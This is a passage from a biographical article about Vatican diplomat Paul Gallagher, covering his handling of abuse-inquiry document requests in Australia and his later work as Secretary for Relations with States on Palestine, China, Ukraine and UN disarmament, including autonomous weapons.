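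The next day Francis Sullivan, who ran the body coordinating the Church's response to the Royal Commission, said on the radio that Gallagher had told him of the handover on 6 December. The National Catholic Reporter then published a fuller account that included the handover. So the standoff had ended nearly two weeks before the first reports of it appeared.

### What the inquiry received

The papers were letters between the bishop of Maitland-Newcastle and the nuncio of the time, and between other people and the nunciature. Cunneen reported that she had already obtained the relevant ones from other sources. Dioceses in Papua New Guinea, New Zealand and the Philippines had also volunteered documents.

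Gallagher's covering letter explained that he had withheld only the messages between the nunciatures in Australia and the Philippines. These "internal communications" were a much smaller category than Knight had feared. Gallagher said they were confidential, as they would be for any country's missions, but assured the inquiry that Brambilla had done what the bishop asked. Cunneen found that other documents in evidence supported this assurance. Those documents do not show how much the nuncio in the Philippines learned about why McAlinden had to leave, though the withheld messages might have.

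His answer about Müller's department was less satisfactory. He wrote that the Congregation had heard of the two cases only in 2012, when both men had been dead for more than six years, and that it had no power to proceed against dead priests. Cunneen took this to mean that the Congregation had no relevant documents, though Gallagher had not quite said so. If someone notified the Congregation in 2012, it presumably held at least the notification, and the request had covered any document that referred to complaints. A notice sent so late probably would not have told her much about what Church officials had done while the priests were alive.

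The delay probably did little damage to the inquiry's findings, since the papers turned out to be duplicates and reached Cunneen well before she reported in May 2014. She had first approached the nunciature nine months after her appointment and nearly two months after opening the public hearings on the Church's conduct. But she could not have known in October that the papers were duplicates, and people who had already waited decades for an explanation had to wait fourteen weeks to find out.

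### Immunity and its critics

Article 24 prevents the host country from searching or seizing a mission's papers, or ordering the mission to produce them. It applies to the nunciature because Australia has had diplomatic relations with the Holy See since 1973. It does not protect the files of Australian dioceses and religious orders. The Royal Commission into Institutional Responses to Child Sexual Abuse issued 669 notices to Church authorities in Australia and obtained 386,268 documents from them (*Opening by Senior Counsel Assisting*, 2017). Cunneen accepted that trying to compel the nunciature to produce documents would be neither appropriate nor effective, and told Gallagher that she was not attempting it.

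But Article 24 does not stop a mission from showing its papers to anyone it chooses. It is therefore incomplete to say that Gallagher "claimed diplomatic immunity" in his November letter, because he asserted the right and then, in the next paragraph, offered to consider waiving part of it. The law also does not explain the delay, since Gallagher could have sent the papers in September if Rome had agreed.

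Peter Gogarty, a campaigner on abuse in the region, told the Newcastle Herald that merely raising immunity showed "the continued arrogance of the Catholic Church". He complained, correctly, that nobody could force the Vatican to cooperate fully. When Francis promoted Gallagher in 2014, a protest statement headed *Rome/Australia–Pope make poor promotion of Australian prelate* accused him of using legal technicalities to conceal evidence of crimes. The statement got his first name and nationality wrong, and also acknowledged that he had "later relented". The accusation of concealment goes beyond the evidence, given what Cunneen said about the papers he supplied.

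Kieran Tapsell, a lawyer and former trainee priest, made a stronger criticism while discussing the Royal Commission, and it applies here too. In the Port Stephens Examiner's *Calls for Vatican diplomatic recognition to end*, he said that the Vatican acts as an independent country when that is convenient, while also running an international organisation that governs the Church everywhere through canon law. A nunciature does both diplomatic work and Church administration. According to Rodger Austin, the inquiry's canon law expert, an Australian bishop who reports an abusive priest to Rome sends the file through the nunciature in Canberra. Removing a suspended priest from a Philippine diocese is personnel management, and an ordinary embassy would have no file on it. But Article 24 covers a mission's documents whatever their subject, so the Church's disciplinary correspondence receives a protection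 that governments designed for diplomacy.

The Church's objection was procedural. Sullivan said the inquiry would get the documents it needed, but that Australia and the Vatican dealt with each other "through the appropriate diplomatic channels". Embassies normally deal with the host country's foreign ministry, but a lawyer for one Australian state was writing directly to an ambassador and to a department in Rome. The Holy See had earlier made the same objection to an Irish inquiry that wrote to it directly. In the letters that Cunneen quotes, however, Gallagher objects to requests that are too general or that seek internal messages, not to the channel.

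The complaint that the request was too general is hard to accept. The inquiry had named two priests and one subject, and in December Gallagher answered essentially the same request. The objection about internal messages was stronger, because governments expect communications between their own missions to stay private.

It is unclear how much of this was Gallagher's decision. He had referred the request to Rome at the start, and a nuncio would not normally open his archives without permission. He spent 20 to 25 minutes with Francis during his annual visit to Rome that November, but his account to *Kairos* describes a spiritual conversation and does not mention the inquiry. Religion News Service reported, in a 2019 article carried by *America*, that he "resisted for months". That fairly describes what the inquiry experienced, though he may have spent some of those months waiting for his superiors.

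The result was fairly open by the standards of papal diplomacy. The Irish Times' *Vatican has never co-operated with Irish inquiries into clerical child sex abuse* notes that an inquiry into the diocese of Cloyne asked the nuncio in Ireland for help and was told he was "unable to assist". The 2019 report treated Gallagher's handover as a precedent that an inquiry in England might use against the nuncio in London.

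### The Royal Commission's request to Rome

The national Royal Commission made its own approaches to the Vatican, separate from Cunneen's. In July 2013 its chair, Justice Peter McClellan, asked for documents on one Australian priest, John Gerard Nestor. He received some in January 2014 and used part of them in a public hearing.

On 22 April 2014 he greatly widened his request, asking for the documents on every case involving an Australian priest so that the commissioners could see how often the Church in Australia had referred accused priests to Rome and what Rome had done about them. CathNews New Zealand's *Vatican won't hand over papers to Aussie abuse commission* reports that the archbishop of Adelaide, Philip Wilson, told the commission that a Vatican department had hindered bishops' efforts to deal with abusive priests in the 1990s.

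The Holy See replied on 1 July that it was "neither possible nor appropriate" to supply all this, but it would answer appropriate and specific requests in future. In *Care Leavers Australia Network 2014*, a speech to a group for people who grew up in care, McClellan (2014) said that the commission had by then received two sets of documents, each about one priest. The Holy See was willing to consider supplying copies of papers that the commission could not get in Australia, but it would not release records of its internal deliberations, which it said any sovereign power keeps confidential.

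Pell defended the refusal when he gave evidence to the commission in August. The New Daily's *Vatican keeps pedophile priest files quiet* (2014) quotes him calling the request for documents on every case "unreasonable". He said the Vatican had provided 5,000 pages in answer to specific requests, and that nearly everything held in Rome was already in Australia. He was probably right about letters between Australia and Rome, since each side would normally keep a copy. But McClellan also wanted to know how officials in Rome had reached their decisions, and notes of their discussions would exist only there. Pell's defence also differed greatly from the guarantee he had given in May 2013.

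McClellan had written to Cardinal Parolin, the Secretary of State, who refused in a letter to the Australian embassy to the Holy See, objecting to the "substantial burden" of finding and copying every file. The correspondence therefore did not need to pass through Gallagher's nunciature, and neither the Royal Commission's account of the exchange nor the Port Stephens Examiner's mentions Gallagher. Parolin may have asked for his advice, but no available document shows that he did. The Secretariat of State made this refusal, and it is wrong to count it as a second one by Gallagher.

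The refusal remained a political issue after the dispute with Cunneen had ended. In 2017, after the commission published the letters, the Australian senator Brian Burston planned a bill to withdraw diplomatic recognition from the Vatican, which he complained was "hiding behind the diplomatic status".

### Finding a bishop for Sydney

During the inquiries, Gallagher also had to help fill the most prominent post in the Australian Church, that of archbishop of Sydney. Francis had called Pell to Rome in February 2014 to run the Vatican's new finance department. An auxiliary bishop, Peter Comensoli, administered the archdiocese while the post was vacant.

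According to the Australian Catholic Bishops Conference's *When a Diocese is Vacant*, bishops regularly send the nuncio the names of priests who might make good bishops. When a diocese falls vacant, he asks for a report on its condition and needs. The report also lists clergy, members of religious orders and lay people he could consult. He then inquires about the possible candidates in strict confidence.

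He uses these to draw up a *terna*, a list of three names, and sends it to Rome with a report and his recommendation. The department for bishops (in 2014, the Congregation for Bishops) votes on the three. It can back the nuncio's choice, prefer another name on the list or ask him for a new list. The head of the department takes the result to the pope, who can accept it, pick someone else on the list, ask for another list or appoint someone nobody has proposed.

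The process leaves outsiders very little to examine afterwards. The successful candidate may not have been the nuncio's first choice, or even on his list.

On 18 September 2014, after about seven months, Francis appointed Anthony Fisher, the bishop of Parramatta in western Sydney, as archbishop of Sydney. Gallagher's one documented act in the process was visiting Fisher to tell him of the pope's decision, which Vatican Radio's *A conversation with Sydney's new Archbishop* mentions. The bishops' conference attached an announcement from the nuncio to its own notice, *New Archbishop of Sydney announced* (2014). Under the usual procedure, Gallagher would also have run the consultation and sent the list, but his recommendation is not public.

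Fisher was in any case an obvious candidate. Whispers in the Loggia's *For Sydney, The Fisher King* (2014), a post on a blog about Church appointments, called the choice "little surprise". Fisher was a Sydney native, a former solicitor and an Oxford-trained bioethicist. He had been Pell's auxiliary bishop from 2003 and had led his own diocese since 2010. A nuncio would have needed a good reason to leave him off the list, so his selection is weak evidence about Gallagher's judgement or standing in Rome.

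Fisher's move meant that Parramatta would need a new bishop. Francis called Gallagher back to Rome in November, before the search for one was complete.

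## Secretary for Relations with States since 2014

On 8 November 2014, Francis announced a reshuffle that brought Gallagher back from Canberra to replace Archbishop Dominique Mamberti, a Moroccan-born French diplomat who had been Secretary for Relations with States for eight years. Mamberti became head of the Apostolic Signatura, the Church's highest court, replacing the American cardinal Raymond Burke. O'Connell noted that Burke had completed a five-year term and that Francis had not confirmed him for another. Burke, a prominent critic of the direction Francis was taking, became patron of the Order of Malta, a far smaller job.

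Vatican Radio explained that popes traditionally choose the Secretary from the diplomatic corps, because its members have represented the pope abroad. That experience is useful because much of what the Secretary knows about a country comes from the nuncio's reports, and someone who has written such reports knows how to read them. But a Secretary need not have been a nuncio. Tauran, Gallagher's chief in the 1990s, was the section's deputy head before his promotion in 1990. Gallagher had worked in the section for five years and as a nuncio for ten.

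Gallagher also knew his new superior, Parolin, who had been his colleague in the 1990s and then the section's deputy head from 2002 to 2009. Because Parolin had done much of the work himself, he presumably needed little background when Gallagher briefed him and would have been difficult to mislead.

Vatican Radio called Gallagher the first native English speaker in the post. Unlike the station's claims about the Academy and Australia, this one appears to be correct. Of the seven men who had held the post or its equivalent since 1953, five were Italian and two were French. Merry del Val, who grew up in England, had been Secretary of State, which is a higher office. Gallagher told the station that he was "honored and humbled" by the choice but "inevitably a little fearful".

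### What the office does

John Paul II divided the Secretariat of State into two sections under the Cardinal Secretary of State in the Vatican's *Pastor Bonus* (1988), the law still in force when Gallagher took over. The Substitute, who is roughly the pope's chief of staff, ran the first section, General Affairs, and Gallagher headed the second. Francis added a third section, for diplomatic staff, in 2017, and kept all three in a new law, the Vatican's *Praedicate Evangelium* (2022). Gallagher's section now has a second deputy for multilateral work and "and International Organizations" in its name, so recent articles give him a longer title, although he has held the same post throughout.

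Under the 2022 law, the section manages the Holy See's diplomatic and political relations with states. It negotiates concordats and other treaties, and must take account of the views of the bishops they affect. It also represents the Holy See in intergovernmental organisations and at their conferences. Other Vatican departments need its approval before publishing anything on international affairs or relations with governments.

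The law also gives the section a part in Church appointments. Another department normally handles the choice of bishops, but in particular circumstances the pope can hand the whole matter to Gallagher's section. Elsewhere, especially where a concordat is in force, the section deals with the government on any point that needs the government's agreement. This is why Gallagher has to answer questions about who becomes a bishop in China.

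Gallagher is usually compared to a foreign minister, and like one he meets foreign ministers as their counterpart, signs treaties and speaks for the Holy See at the United Nations. His role inside the Vatican is less like a foreign minister's. A foreign minister normally has charge of his country's diplomats and of relations with the foreign embassies in his capital. In the Vatican, the section for diplomatic staff looks after the nuncios' working conditions and continuing training, and General Affairs deals with the ambassadors other states send to the Holy See.

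O'Connell ranked Gallagher's job as the third highest in the Vatican, but Cardinal Parolin, the Secretary of State and Gallagher's superior, is also a diplomat and takes a direct part in foreign policy. Parolin signed the refusal to Australia's Royal Commission in 2014. According to Catholic Culture's *Cardinal Parolin addresses UN meetings on AI, Declaration on Right to Development*, he spoke at two UN meetings on a single day in September 2026. The pope can also send other envoys, and for Ukraine he has used Cardinal Matteo Zuppi, the archbishop of Bologna. So a policy that Gallagher announces may have come from the pope, from Parolin or from Gallagher's own section, and outsiders can rarely tell which.

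### Palestine, China and Ukraine

On 26 June 2015 Gallagher and the Palestinian foreign minister, Riad al-Malki, signed a treaty between the Holy See and Palestine in the Apostolic Palace. Negotiators had settled the text on 13 May. The treaty, which came into force in January 2016, protects religious freedom and the Church's position in Palestinian territory. Gallagher hoped it might also be "a stimulus" to ending the conflict with Israel, and that a two-state solution would come soon. That solution depended on Israel, which was not a party to the treaty, and none had been reached when the Gaza war began in October 2023.

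In February 2020 Gallagher met China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, in Munich. Reuters called it an extremely rare high-level meeting, since China and the Holy See had no diplomatic relations. Their provisional agreement on the appointment of bishops, signed in 2018, was due to expire that autumn, and they renewed it in October. It is unknown whether the Munich meeting helped bring about the renewal, because officials had been negotiating for years and the agreement is secret.

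Gallagher went to Ukraine in May 2022, three months after Russia's full-scale invasion, and described Russia as the aggressor. Francis had repeatedly condemned the war but had generally avoided naming the country responsible. When *America* asked Gallagher that July whether he had spoken in the pope's name, he said he had spoken for the Holy See, and that "the Holy Father hasn't corrected me so far". As secretary, Gallagher could speak more plainly than the pope had, and the pope's silence made his statement official. At the end of August the Holy See issued a statement saying that Russia had started the war, which was consistent with Gallagher's description.

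He returned to Ukraine in July 2026, formally to mark thirty-five years since the Latin-rite Church, to which most Catholics elsewhere belong, had its structures restored there. Catholic Culture's *Archbishop Gallagher begins visit to Ukraine; Cardinal Zuppi concludes mission there* reports that he arrived as Pope Leo's special envoy on 17 July, the day after Zuppi finished a separate visit in which he discussed the release of prisoners and the return of Ukrainian children taken to Russia. Gallagher told the Latin-rite archbishop of Lviv that "we must create the right conditions for a just peace", met the head of the larger Ukrainian Greek Catholic Church, and ended his trip by meeting President Volodymyr Zelensky on 20 July.

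Five weeks later he visited Moscow. The Tablet's *‘Diplomacy is the road to follow’ says Gallagher after Moscow visit* (2026) dates the trip to 24–28 August and says that he met the foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, and Yuri Ushakov, President Putin's foreign policy aide. At a press conference with Lavrov, Gallagher said that the war "must end" and acknowledged that they differed substantially in how they judged it. Afterwards, according to The Catholic Herald's *Archbishop Gallagher reflects on ‘difficult dialogue’ with Lavrov*, he said he had made a general appeal for peace and left the terms of a settlement to the two warring countries. Before he left Rome, Leo had told him to insist on the humanitarian side.

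The trip brought no announced breakthrough. The Vatican had repeatedly offered to host peace talks, but Gallagher came away thinking that there was no desire for its direct involvement. On 27 October he explained that the White House and Russia both wanted the Holy See to support negotiations rather than take a direct part in them, according to Catholic Culture's *Archbishop Gallagher says Pope wants Ukraine war to end*. He promised continued work on humanitarian issues, prisoner exchanges and the deported children.

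### Neutrality and its critics

Critics of this kind of diplomacy object that talking to everyone can mean treating an aggressor and its victim alike. Ukraine's government was angriest in March 2024, when it summoned the nuncio in Kyiv to protest after Francis said in an interview that it took courage to raise the white flag and negotiate. A visit to Moscow by the pope's senior diplomat is open to a similar complaint, since most European governments had cut such contacts and Russia could use pictures of it as proof that it was not isolated.

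Gallagher answered part of this in August 2026. He accepted that every state was entitled to its own strategy, but said that "isolating people, countries, frankly, does not help". The Holy See, he said, was asking countries that would not go to Moscow to consider whether what they had done so far was "producing results". He argued that all wars end in negotiation, and that the longer this one continues, the harder it will be to restore relations. His own journey to Moscow took more than twelve hours instead of four because there were no direct flights from the European Union, and he cited this as a sign of how much the Holy See wanted the conversation.

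His challenge to other governments is fair, but it also applies to the Holy See, whose contacts with Moscow had not ended the war either. The humanitarian case for those contacts is much stronger, because nobody can bring prisoners or children home from Russia without Russian consent. Keeping a channel open also doesn't oblige the Holy See to be neutral about who is to blame. Gallagher called Russia the aggressor in 2022 and still met Lavrov in 2026. He avoids making agreement about the past a condition for talking.

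China is a harder case for Gallagher because the Holy See has signed an agreement on bishops there. The Catholic Herald's *Vatican foreign minister* (2026) sets out the main complaints about it. The text is still confidential. Observers believe it lets the Chinese Communist Party select candidates and gives the pope a veto, but in practice the party regularly appears to be in control. Gallagher told a small group of Vatican journalists in October 2026 that the "imperfections are evident", but that the situation was "certainly an improvement" on what came before.

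That reply is candid. Before 2018 the Chinese authorities had bishops ordained without the pope's approval, so even a weak veto is a gain for Rome. But the reply does not address the secrecy. Without the agreement's text, or a list of the candidates the pope has turned down, outsiders cannot check whether the veto works and must largely trust Gallagher's judgement that things have improved.

### At the United Nations

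Much of the section's multilateral work consists of speeches. The Holy See is an observer at the UN and has no vote in the General Assembly, so Gallagher must rely mostly on persuasion there. In September 2025 he gave at least three addresses in New York in five days. Independent Catholic News (2025) printed the text of one on nuclear weapons, in which he urged governments "to act decisively", and reported that he called on them to join the treaty banning such weapons.

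The broadest of the three was his speech to the General Assembly on 29 September, published as the Holy See's *Better Together* (2025). He said that world military spending had reached $2.72 trillion in 2024, and he renewed a proposal to put a fraction of such spending into a fund against hunger and poverty. He said that no just or reasonable motive could justify even possessing nuclear weapons, and that rich countries should cancel the debts of countries that will never be able to repay. He also asked for an international ban on surrogate motherhood and restated the Church's opposition to abortion and euthanasia. Few governments would accept all of these positions, but Gallagher can present them together because he speaks for a Church whose teaching does not match the positions of any voting bloc.

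His speech to the Security Council on artificial intelligence, on 25 September 2025, was narrower. In the text published by the Holy See (2025), he allowed that AI could help with development, peace and human rights, then turned to lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. He argued that they lack "the unique human capacity for moral judgment". He asked for an immediate moratorium on developing or using them, and for a binding treaty to keep decisions over life and death under meaningful human control. He added that putting AI into nuclear command and control would bring new and unknown risks. This continued existing policy, since The Star's *Vatican presses world leaders at UN to work on rules* (2023) reports him asking for much the same pause two years earlier. In another statement to the UN in October 2025, the Holy See (2025) backed the Secretary-General's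 call for a binding ban by 2026. Governments will not meet that date. Pope Leo encouraged them before a conference in Geneva in November 2026 by saying that AI must be "disarmed", according to Silverman's *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks* (2026). The conference agreed to start work on rules but left open whether they would be binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026).

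### His view of papal diplomacy

In 2014 Gallagher doubted whether papal diplomacy is a vocation, but his doubt was milder than it sounds when quoted alone. In the next sentence he called the work "a calling within the Church that is extremely valid". Since a vocation is a calling, he can hardly have meant that God has nothing to do with it. He meant that he was a priest first, and that diplomacy was something a priest might be asked to do.

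That leaves little conflict with the 2024 lecture, in which he reportedly did call diplomacy a vocation. The remarks that the Australian site CathNews quotes directly from it are more practical. He said papal diplomacy "must pay the normal costs of all diplomatic negotiations", but must not neglect the theological truths at stake in the Church's relations with a state. Even if he did use the word "vocation", he said nothing on record to suggest that he now put diplomacy before priesthood, so there is no good evidence that his view changed.

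He has also remained modest about what diplomacy can achieve. In 2014 he said he had met "very little hostility" to the Holy See and that governments saw value in it. In August 2026 he told Russia and Ukraine that they had only to ask for Rome's help, though he described its resources as "modest". He also encouraged Catholics in Russia to work for reconciliation, according to The Catholic Herald's *Archbishop Gallagher says Catholics in Russia are ‘agents of peace’*.

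King Charles knighted Gallagher in October 2025, according to the Archdiocese of Liverpool's *Liverpool's Archbishop Paul Gallagher receives Royal honour during historic Vatican visit* (2025). Gallagher was still in office at the start of December 2026. Catholic Culture reported on 5 December that he had asked the European security organisation's members to recover "the courage to negotiate and the political will to cooperate". By then he had been Secretary for just over twelve years. Since 1953, only Tauran and Antonio Samorè, who held the equivalent post until 1967, have served longer.
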